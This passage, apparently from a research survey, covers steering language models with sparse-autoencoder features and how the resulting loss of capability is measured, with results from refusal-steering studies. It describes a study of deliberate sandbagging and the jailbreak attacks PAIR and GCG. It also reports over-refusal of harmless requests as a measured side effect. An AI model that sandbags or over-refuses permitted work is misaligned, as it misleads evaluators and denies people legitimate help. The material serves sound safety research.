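These predictions all assume that a direction keeps roughly the same meaning as the strength changes. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In another experiment, he found two vectors that each steer the model toward their own task, but whose sum steers it toward a third, unrelated one.

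SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts are directions. Anthropic's researchers have stated it as two claims: a longer vector means a more intense version of the concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt's experiments give a counterexample to each.

Thresholds in later layers are enough to make the same steering direction promote different behaviours at different strengths. Suppose that one neuron promotes behaviour A by α − 2 once the steering strength α exceeds 2. A second neuron switches on above 6, promotes behaviour B by α − 6, and suppresses A by twice that amount. At a strength of 5, the net push is 3 on A and 0 on B. At 10, it is 8 − 8 = 0 on A and 4 on B.

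Hewitt anticipates the objection that directions found by optimisation may be unlike the ones a model naturally uses. He sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences between averages more natural, and notes that optimised vectors steer better with less loss of quality. He also challenges critics to define naturalness in a way that rules out his counterexamples. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims the hypothesis always holds. But a search over every possible direction can find very rare ones, so the experiments don't show how many SAE features behave this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found some SAE features whose effects didn't match their labels as the steering strength changed, but in one of the clearest cases the quality of the text was already deteriorating.

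Some evidence suggests that directions that steer well differ from SAE features. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used an SAE to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts, produced by four methods in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The feature for the right concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Steering might work through directions the SAE lacks, but the result might also come from the decomposition itself, since Mayne and colleagues had found that decomposing steering vectors with SAEs gives misleading results.

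Testing a feature's side effects at one steering strength may reveal little about its side effects at another. A feature that seems free of side effects at a strength of 1 in Duan's experiment could have quite different effects at 10. Similarly, testing features separately may not show the side effects of steering with several at once.

### The dispute over superposition

The usual explanation for entanglement is superposition. This hypothesis grew out of work on neurons, the units inside a network's MLP layers, many of which seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the evidence for it. In a famous example from an image model, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped to find this circuit, now thinks that it was ordinary generalisation, and that later neurons never recovered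 the car feature from the combination. After changes to the same model's architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more detailed measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted whether those neurons would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

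Other work also supports neurons as a unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects and found that about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This circuit was as small as the ones they obtained from SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

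inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models and got a less tidy result. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, the share of neurons a model needs at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A larger model therefore uses its neurons more selectively, but anyone trying to explain a single token has more of them to account for.

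This dispute is mostly about neurons, whereas SAE steering usually acts on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has much more need for compression. In Gemma, 286,000 neurons across all the layers write to a stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles to one another. That doesn't prove superposition, because neurons with related meanings could usefully write in similar directions. But features could still overlap in the stream even if there were no superposition in the neurons.

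If Cammarata is right, the SAE dictionary would be responsible for more of the side effects. Splitting and absorption would be faults of an unnecessary tool, and a push along an SAE direction might combine the outputs of many neurons that normally act separately. Steering with individual neurons might then be more precise. It could still cause side effects, because later layers would still read from a shared stream and a large enough push would still overwhelm the other information in it.

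### Entangled features or a crude intervention

Steering could harm other abilities for two reasons. The model itself may entangle the features, so that no intervention could change the intended behaviour without affecting others. The intervention may also be crude, using an inaccurate direction, pushing too hard, or acting on tokens where the feature would never normally be active. Both could be true of the same feature, with entanglement causing a small loss at low strengths and crude steering causing a collapse at high ones.

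Existing results don't settle why steering one feature disturbs others. Louapre saw an abrupt breakdown as strength increased, which suggests that the push was too large. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that certain features did more harm than random pushes of equal size. Those features could have inaccurate directions, so this finding doesn't show that the model is entangled. The following experiments would help to distinguish entanglement from inaccurate directions.

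| Experiment | Result if the model entangles the features | Result if the intervention is crude |
|---|---|---|
| Steer only to activations that the feature reaches in ordinary text, and only on tokens where it could plausibly be active | Most of the harm remains | Most of the harm disappears |
| Compare steering with a prompt that activates the feature equally strongly | Both harm the other task | Only steering harms it |
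| Train other steering vectors to produce the same change in behaviour | They all do similar harm | Some do much less |
| Remove the part of the push to which the other task is sensitive | The intended effect disappears too | The intended effect survives and the task recovers |

Adding a sentence about a bridge to a mathematics problem activates the bridge feature, but it also makes the problem longer and more distracting. A fair prompt comparison would also test the problem with a sentence of the same length about something else.

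Removing part of the push is the most direct test. If g is the gradient of the model's score on the other task, the experimenter would steer with

$$d' = d - \frac{d \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g$$

which is at right angles to g. If d has a cosine of 0.25 with g, the new direction keeps 97% of the original length, so there is no geometric reason for the intended effect to disappear. If it does disappear, the model probably relies on the same component for both. But g describes the response only to a small push on one particular prompt, so the experimenter would have to start with low strengths and recalculate g as they increased.

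## How loss of general capability is measured

Researchers check whether steering has harmed a model's other abilities by giving the same tests to the steered and unsteered models and comparing the results. Each kind of test misses some kinds of harm. A steered model can keep its score on a knowledge quiz but lose the ability to finish a calculation, or it can write fluent paragraphs that contain factual errors.

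### Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

The usual measure is accuracy on a public set of questions such as MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. Some testers let the model write an answer and then search that answer for a letter. Others take whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, which takes less compute and always yields a valid answer. MMLU is good at detecting lost factual knowledge, but it's a poor measure of whether a model can still complete long tasks.

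GSM8K consists of school math problems that the model solves in writing. One mistake in the reasoning can make the answer wrong, so the test detects disruptions that a test without written reasoning would miss.

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. *TRACESTEER* (2026) describes two ways of scoring it. In the multiple-choice version, the model should give a true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones supplied. In the open-ended version, a second language model judges whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. A model steered towards caution could score well on truth alone by repeatedly answering "I don't know", so *TRACESTEER* also reports a score that combines truth and informativeness.

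Random guessing earns points on any multiple-choice test. *Steerable by Design* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling scores so that 25% on a four-option test counts as zero. On that scale, a fall from 66% to 46% becomes a fall from 55% to 28%. The model has lost about half its advantage over guessing, although its raw score is only 30% lower.

MMLU can barely measure capability loss in a model that already scores near 25%, the score expected from guessing. *Deep Noir* (2026) steered three models of about 1 billion parameters whose MMLU scores were between 22% and 29%. Steering towards spam changed the scores by −9.5, +8.5 and −2.5 points on 200 questions. The paper calls these changes noisy, and the 8.5-point gain supports this.

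### Perplexity and divergence

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, token by token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Measuring it on ordinary human writing requires no grading and uses thousands of tokens, so it can detect small, widespread damage. For example, *How Far Can You Steer?* scored 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text per model. However, perplexity also rises when steering works as intended. A model steered towards bridges will assign more probability to words about bridges in an article about butterflies, and so predict the article worse, even if its knowledge of butterflies is intact.

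Some researchers instead measure perplexity on the model's own answers to check fluency. Bad answers can score well on this measure, because stock phrases are easy to predict. Goyal and Daumé (2026) used neutral requests in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* because a model that answered everything with "I cannot answer" would look very fluent. Repetition is also easy to predict, so it needs a separate check. In *Model vs. User* (2026), one steering method raised a repetition score for a Qwen model from 0.09 to 0.74 in a condition where coherence collapsed.

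KL divergence compares the steered model's predictions with the unsteered model's, without using any correct answer. With p for the unsteered probabilities and q for the steered ones, the divergence at one token is

$$D = \sum_{j} p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. On prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, it shows how much steering has changed the model, but not whether the change matters. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and a wrong digit 0.1, and steering swaps them. The divergence at that token is 1.76. If the other 199 tokens of the solution are unaffected, the average is below 0.01, yet the answer is now usually wrong. Swapping "start" and "begin" in the same way gives the same divergence and does no harm. Duan's collateral spread, the count of later features that steering moves, has the same limitation.

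### Coherence and refusals

Researchers often have a language model grade the steered text. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate only the coherence of each answer, from 1 to 5. This catches broken grammar, repetitive loops and answers that drift off topic, but it would miss a clear, well-organised answer that is wrong.

Coherence correlates only weakly with accuracy, at about 0.3 across the answers that Sprejer and colleagues collected from two Llama models. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were correct 30–35% of the time, and those rated 5 were correct 70–90%. Some of this correlation probably comes from the difficulty of the questions, since a model may both ramble and fail on a hard one. In *Deep Noir*, a custom coherence measure showed no change over 117 comparisons, while spam steering lowered the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter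 Mistral model by 10 points.

A model judge's scores also need to be checked against human scores. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared scores from a panel of three model judges with human scores on 180 steered and unsteered answers and found a correlation of 0.927. Neither Sprejer and colleagues nor *How Far Can You Steer?* checked their judges against human scores.

Refusals of harmless requests are another loss that knowledge tests can miss, as the CorrSteer results showed. The usual test uses requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Results depend heavily on which requests are chosen. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 84% of the requests in one set used by Goyal and Daumé and 43% in another.

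Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", which means that gibberish counts as compliance. A sharp fall in refusals at high steering strength could mean that the model has become more helpful or that it has stopped making sense. Someone has to read a sample of answers to tell which.

### Plotting the effect against the loss

A loss of capability is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's behaviour changed. Suppose two features both make a model refuse more harmful requests. At a strength of 4, feature A raises the refusal rate by 10 points and lowers the MMLU score by 1 point, while feature B raises the refusal rate by 30 points and lowers the MMLU score by 4. But if A needs a strength of 8 to raise the refusal rate by 30 points, and lowers the MMLU score by 6 points at that strength, B is the better choice for anyone who wants that increase.

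A fair comparison measures the loss of general capability at equal target effect, which requires testing each feature over a range of strengths. The results form a curve, with the target effect on one axis and the loss on the other. The curve also shows where steering stops working. In Louapre's experiment, mentions of the Eiffel Tower fell again at high strengths, so steering more strongly past that point did more damage with less of the intended effect. A method that never reaches the required effect can't be compared this way, however little damage it does.

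*How Far Can You Steer?* turns the curve into a rule for choosing a strength. It steered four models of 7–8 billion parameters with contrastive vectors, not SAE features, for seven behaviours. For each strength α it measured the behavioural gain G(α) and the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage). It then solved

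$$\max_{\alpha}\; G(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% interval for the change on benchmark k, and ε is the largest acceptable loss. Using the lower end puts the burden of proof on steering. A strength counts as safe only if the data rule out a larger loss.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, plotted such curves for a much wider set of methods, including two based on SAEs, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A judge scored how clearly each answer expressed the target concept. The loss was an average over eleven measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusal, social bias and truthfulness. A single average makes the plot easier to read but can hide a serious failure. If each measure runs from 0 to 1, a drop of 0.5 in mathematics alone adds only about 0.05 to the average loss.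 Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied from one measure to another. A combined score like AxBench's has a similar weakness, and it leaves out knowledge and mathematics.

Some weak interventions improved unrelated scores. Yang and colleagues tested whether any small disturbance would do the same by reversing the steering direction, and the gains disappeared or turned into losses. They take this as a sign that the concepts were entangled.

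Testing only in English can underestimate the loss of capability from steering. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B on requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of 13 methods, steering reduced the relevance of answers to the request more in the other languages than in English, while the intended concept usually came through about as strongly.

### Control runs

A fall in a benchmark score has several possible causes, and each of the following runs helps to isolate one of them.

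| Control | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| The unsteered model, with the same questions and settings | The total effect of the procedure |
| The SAE's reconstruction, with no feature changed | Harm from discarding the reconstruction error, if the program does so |
| A random direction of equal length | Harm from any push of that size |
| An unrelated SAE feature, pushed equally far | Harm from pushing along SAE directions in general |
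| A prompt that asks for the same behaviour | The cost of the behaviour itself |

A single random direction is not enough as a control, because some random directions do more harm than others. *How Far Can You Steer?* drew 20 random directions for each of 109 steering settings. It also built vectors from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and rescaled random directions until they disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all three controls stayed near zero. So the change in behaviour depended on the direction. Testing whether the loss of capability also depended on it would require benchmark scores for the random directions.

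An unrelated SAE feature is a stricter control than a random direction because the model's activations often vary along a feature's direction, while a random direction spreads its effect thinly over everything the model represents. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* instructed Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag, meaning to perform worse than it could, and then tried to undo this by steering with SAE features. Steering recovered up to about 25% of the hidden ability, but features related to deception or evaluation did only slightly better than unrelated ones, and the results were mixed. Without the unrelated features for comparison, the recovery would have looked like evidence that the features' labels were right.

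The prompt control tests whether a behaviour itself lowers accuracy, however it is produced. For example, a model that jokes while solving a physics problem may get it wrong whether it was prompted or steered to joke. Sprejer and colleagues included this control and found that prompting did not lower accuracy, but it also hardly changed the behaviour. On the smaller Llama model, prompting raised the average behaviour score by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.56 for steering. Some of the extra accuracy loss under steering could therefore come from the stronger behaviour.

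### When a score misleads

A model can score lower without losing any knowledge, most simply by giving its answer in the wrong format. Sprejer and colleagues asked for each answer inside a tag and counted a missing tag as an error. They defend this on the grounds that missing tags mostly accompanied incoherent text. This is reasonable for measuring whether the steered model is usable, but less so for measuring what it still knows.

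*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered a model to reason in Chinese while it answered 200 easy science questions. At moderate strength, 98% of responses contained Chinese reasoning and 80.5% were correct, although steering also caused more formatting failures. At high strength, every response was in Chinese but none contained a valid final answer, so accuracy was zero whether or not the model still knew the science.

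Strict format requirements can also hide a loss of capability. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma 2 2B scored 0% on GSM8K before any steering, mostly because it ignored the required format, so steering could not lower its score. When they graded more leniently, the steered and unsteered versions scored about the same. Steering can even raise a score by getting the model to follow the format, which may explain much of CorrSteer's gain on MMLU.

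On multiple-choice tests, a steered model may drift towards one letter. Suppose a model answers 66% of questions correctly, and steering makes it choose A on a random 30% of them regardless of content. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, its accuracy falls to

$$0.7 \times 66\% + 0.3 \times 25\% = 53.7\%$$

The model's score has dropped 12 points with no loss of knowledge. A tester can detect this by counting how often the model chooses each letter, or by shuffling the options and asking again. The problem is worse for steering vectors built from pairs of lettered answers, because the vector may partly encode the letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* recommends relabeling the answers after building the vector to see whether the effect persists.

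Refusals are a third source of false errors. MMLU includes questions on medicine, law and computer security, and a model steered towards caution may refuse to answer some of them. A grader that checks only for the right letter marks each refusal as wrong. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong, refused and unreadable answers separately takes no extra work and avoids most of this confusion.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

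A multiple-choice answer can take a single token, while a written solution may take hundreds, all of them steered. If steering has a 0.2% chance of derailing the model at each token, it spoils one in 500 single-token answers but about a third of 200-token solutions. If the tester only compares the probabilities of the answer letters, derailment can't show up at all, because the test picks whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable, even when the model's most likely next token is gibberish.

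In experiments from November 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?* tested contrastive steering vectors at settings chosen to keep the accuracy loss on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within 3 points. At those settings, accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Perplexity tended to rise more when the added vector was larger relative to the residual stream (a correlation of 0.82). The GSM8K figure is less certain because each setting was tested on only 64 questions, and the fall was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 14 of the 56 settings.

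Written answers also failed in ways that two-option questions cannot reveal. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, seven from steering it away from refusal and five from steering it towards hallucination. *How Far Can You Steer?* removed these sets before grading, so its average scores for written answers leave out the worst failures.

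Measurements of the target behaviour have the same problem. In the written answers, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* likewise found a vector that strongly increased refusal on two-option questions but not in written answers, and another that strongly increased sycophancy (flattering agreement) in written answers but not on two-option questions.

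A gap between choosing an answer and writing one also appears outside steering. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied models with some of their weights removed. These models often picked the right answer from a list but failed to produce it when asked directly. The rate of this error was 28% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Phi-3-mini.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so its score has a margin of error. For a score p on n independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

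$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval as p ± 1.96 SE. Sprejer and colleagues used 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and their prompted Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% correctly. For a single pass through 171 independent questions, that gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{171}} \approx 0.036 \qquad\qquad 1.96 \times 0.036 \approx 0.07$$

or 66% ± 7 points. The model's accuracy over all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 73%.

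Comparing the two models question by question narrows the margin of error, because both tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose steering turns 20 of the 171 answers from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, a net loss of 7 points. If a tester compares only the two overall scores, the margin on this loss is about ±10 points, so the loss could be due to chance. If the tester uses the differences on individual questions, the margin is ±6 points, and the resulting interval excludes zero. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever both models answer the same questions.

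Asking the same questions many times does not have the same value as asking new ones. Sprejer and colleagues reused their 171 questions for all 14 behaviours, so each method produced 2,394 answers. Treating these as independent would shrink the margin to ±1.9 points. But a question that is hard for a model told to be funny is probably also hard for the same model told to be concise. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is larger than the naive figure by a factor of

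$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If ρ is 0.5, the margin is ±5.2 points, and if the answers to each question always agree, it returns to ±7. The 20-point fall that Sprejer and colleagues report under steering is well outside all of these margins, but a difference of 3 or 4 points would not be.

Miller recommends treating all the answers to one question, or all the questions about one passage, as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

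Reuse also creates false discoveries. If steering had no effect on accuracy for any of 14 behaviours, and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51%. Choosing the best of many settings is riskier still. If 20 features have no effect and each is measured with a standard error of 3 points, the best will appear to improve accuracy by 5 to 6 points on average, assuming the errors are independent.

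The remedy is to choose the feature and strength on one set of questions and report the result on another. *How Far Can You Steer?* did this and found that many choices exceeded the allowed loss on the second set. With a limit of 1 point, 24 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable strength on the first set, but only 9 of those 24 stayed within the limit on the second. With a limit of 3 points, 44 of the 55 combinations with a usable strength did.

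Some of the failures at the 1-point limit probably happen because the test is strict. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, equally often for better and for worse. The true loss is zero, but the 95% margin is ±1.1 points. This harmless intervention would fail more often than not, because the lower end of the interval would fall below −1. The paper acknowledges that its strictest limit is sensitive to this kind of uncertainty.

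When a model picks its words at random, its score varies from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Answering each question several times reduces the variance, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Running the unsteered model twice gives a direct estimate of how much scores can differ when nothing has changed.

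### General, control and robust specificity

Even precise scores can miss the behaviours that steering is most likely to disturb. Goyal and Daumé call an intervention specific if it changes only the intended property, and divide specificity into three kinds. They tested each kind in two settings: reducing refusals of harmless requests, and making models rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training.

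| Kind of specificity | What steering should preserve | Test when reducing refusals | Test when increasing reliance on a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | MMLU, GSM8K, perplexity | The same |
| Control | Closely related behaviour | Refusing harmful requests | Answering from memory when there is no text |
| Robustness | The related behaviour under altered conditions | Refusing harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak | Answering correctly despite a distracting text |

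Goyal and Daumé tried five steering methods on four small models. They left out SAE steering, citing earlier work in which it performed worse than other methods and could damage capabilities.

When reducing refusals, general specificity mostly held. The only statistically significant losses on MMLU and GSM8K came from one method in Qwen 2.5 7B, which lowered MMLU by 29 points. The absence of a significant loss is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, since each test had 500 questions. Two methods lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B by 7 and 8 points without reaching significance. Showing that a loss is small requires an interval that excludes large ones, as in the rule used by *How Far Can You Steer?*

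Control specificity was also fairly well preserved, but robustness was not. The table gives the safety score on harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. Changes are in percentage points, and each range covers the five methods.

| Model | Harmful requests, unsteered | Change with steering | With a jailbreak, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
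| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

These vectors came from training examples that included refusals of harmful requests, or from a method designed to preserve those refusals, so the safeguard worked only on the kind of request it was built from. The results for supplied texts were similar. Accuracy when answering from memory hardly changed, but with a distracting text Qwen's accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the method.

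To explain this, Goyal and Daumé examined the models' activations and found that adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moved its activations towards those of harmless requests. A vector that makes a model comply with everything in that region will therefore also make it comply with the disguised request. This explanation doesn't depend on how the vector was found, so an SAE feature that lowers refusals could have the same weakness. Testing such a feature on MMLU would cover only general specificity. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar point about sycophancy vectors, which can pass a test of the target behaviour and still reduce factual reliability or weaken refusals.

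*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 study of steering in general rather than SAEs in particular, found that a single score can improve for the wrong reason. It compared pretrained and fine-tuned models, using steering to reduce social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and aggregate scores hid the difference. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning squeezes a model's activity into fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. Detecting this failure requires counting each type of output separately before and after steering, to check that steering reduced the type it was meant to reduce.

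## What steering has cost in experiments

In published experiments, steering with SAE features has caused anything from no measurable loss of capability to the loss of nearly all of a model's arithmetic ability. Four studies cover most of that range. O'Brien and colleagues made two small models refuse more requests, and Anthropic changed the social and political biases of Claude 3 Sonnet. Sprejer and colleagues changed the tone of two Llama models, and Zwirner, Hu and colleagues changed the language that three small models wrote in (*Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, 2026). All the models date from 2024.

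### Making Phi-3 Mini refuse

O'Brien and colleagues first published their refusal study in November 2024 and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They found candidate features with a single prompt, asking Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail and collecting the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then amplified each feature in turn while the model answered 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests that includes many jailbreaks. Without steering, the model refused about 58% of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 features raised that figure when amplified.

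Steering with feature 22373 raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to 97%, but it also raised the rate on safe ones to 65%. With feature 20528, the rates were 84% and 18%. O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 for their main experiments because it had the strongest effect, although it made the model worse at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 points without steering, 32 points with feature 22373 and about 67 with feature 20528.

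The table gives the full results with each feature clamped at 12. XSTest is a set of requests that includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Measure | No steering | Feature 22373 | Feature 20528 | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 79.1% | 98.8% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 19.5% | 90.3% |
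| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 45.6% | 34.4% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 36.0% | 57.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 53.8% | 55.2% | 53.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 35.6% | 76.9% | 8.3% |

Steering with feature 22373 removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU and more than half its score on GSM8K. Steering with both features reduced its MMLU score to about the level of guessing and left it hardly able to do school mathematics.

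Lower clamp values gave less protection against some attacks. In an attack called PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. Averaged over five harmful goals, PAIR succeeded 91.4% of the time against the unsteered model. Clamping feature 22373 at 4 reduced this only to 86.9%, while clamping it at 10 reduced it to 41.1% and at 12 to 10.0%. Stopping most PAIR attacks with this feature therefore requires about the strength at which benchmark scores collapsed.

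Steering against another kind of attack, GCG, reduced capability much less. GCG adds a string of characters to a request, chosen using the model's own gradients to make the model start its answer with "Sure". Clamping both features at 4 cut the success rate from about 54% to 13%. MMLU fell by 3 points, and GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 84.5%. At 6, the success rate was 3.3% and MMLU was down 7 points. However, O'Brien and colleagues computed the strings against the unsteered model. An attacker who computed them with steering on might do considerably better.

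### Where the lost points went

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The losses also weren't concentrated in sensitive subjects. The marketing score, for example, fell from 89% to 41%. Scores fell most in world history, from 81% to 27%, and least in college mathematics, from 35% to 30%, but the mathematics score was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

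Part of the fall on MMLU may be a habit of answering C. The steered model picked C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly. Suppose that it answered C regardless of content on a random share c of the questions, and otherwise did as well as before. Its score would be

$$(1-c)\times 68.8\% + c \times 25\%$$

which equals the observed 36.0% when c is 0.75. The habit could therefore explain the whole fall only if it took over three questions in four. It can't explain the fall on GSM8K, which has no letters to choose from. One of the problems that the steered model got wrong describes a building with 15 floors of 8 flats, three quarters of them occupied, and asks how many are empty. The answer is 30. The model gave 270, more than twice the number of flats in the building.

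The SAE's imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain the losses either. With the SAE in place and no feature changed, Phi-3 Mini scored 66.5% on MMLU, about 2 points below its score without the SAE, and 85.7% on GSM8K, where the SAE caused no drop.

### A feature for philosophy

To test whether the harm was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified another feature from the same set of 52. This feature made Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy whatever the prompt. When someone asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model discussed Kant's idea of a self beyond appearances. It also attributed the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Benchmark scores fell as much as they had with the refusal feature, and in some cases more.

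O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses come from the limitations of feature steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and capability. The philosophy result makes it hard to attribute the losses to refusal. It is weaker evidence that feature steering in general is the cause, because feature 20528 did much less damage to mathematics at the same clamp value and in the same layer. The SAE's decoder directions all have the same length, so clamping any inactive feature at 12 moves the residual stream the same distance. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the move as well as its size.

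The philosophy feature also shows that a model that doesn't refuse an unsafe prompt may still not help with it. In the first search, steering with this feature lowered refusals of unsafe prompts to 34%. But when someone asked the steered model how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, it treated sabotage as a critique of reason and society and gave no useful help.

### Llama 3.1 8B at different strengths

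O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B, again at the sixth layer, and this time reported results for many clamp values. The table shows results for feature 28305, the better of the two.

| Clamp | Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
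| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Raising the clamp to 1.5 increased the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 13 percentage points and barely lowered its scores on GSM8K and MMLU. Raising it from 2.5 to 3.0 increased the refusal rate by 2 points, but lowered the GSM8K score by 54 points. MMLU fell by only 6 points, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the collapse on GSM8K.

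The paper's summary of this experiment uses only the clamp of 2.5 and contains a copying error. It lists the steered Llama's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts as 60.65%, which is actually the GSM8K score. The detailed results give a refusal rate of 8.0%, the same as without steering. In a poster on the same work, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, O'Brien and colleagues call the degradation "catastrophic". That is accurate for the higher clamp values in both models but not for the lower ones in Llama.

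The second Llama feature, 22992, allows an unusually fair comparison. Clamped at 2.5, it made the model refuse 76.5% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts, exactly the rate that feature 28305 reached at 2.0. The side effects at those settings were very different:

| Feature and clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28305 at 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
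| 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5% | 7.9% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 38.9% |

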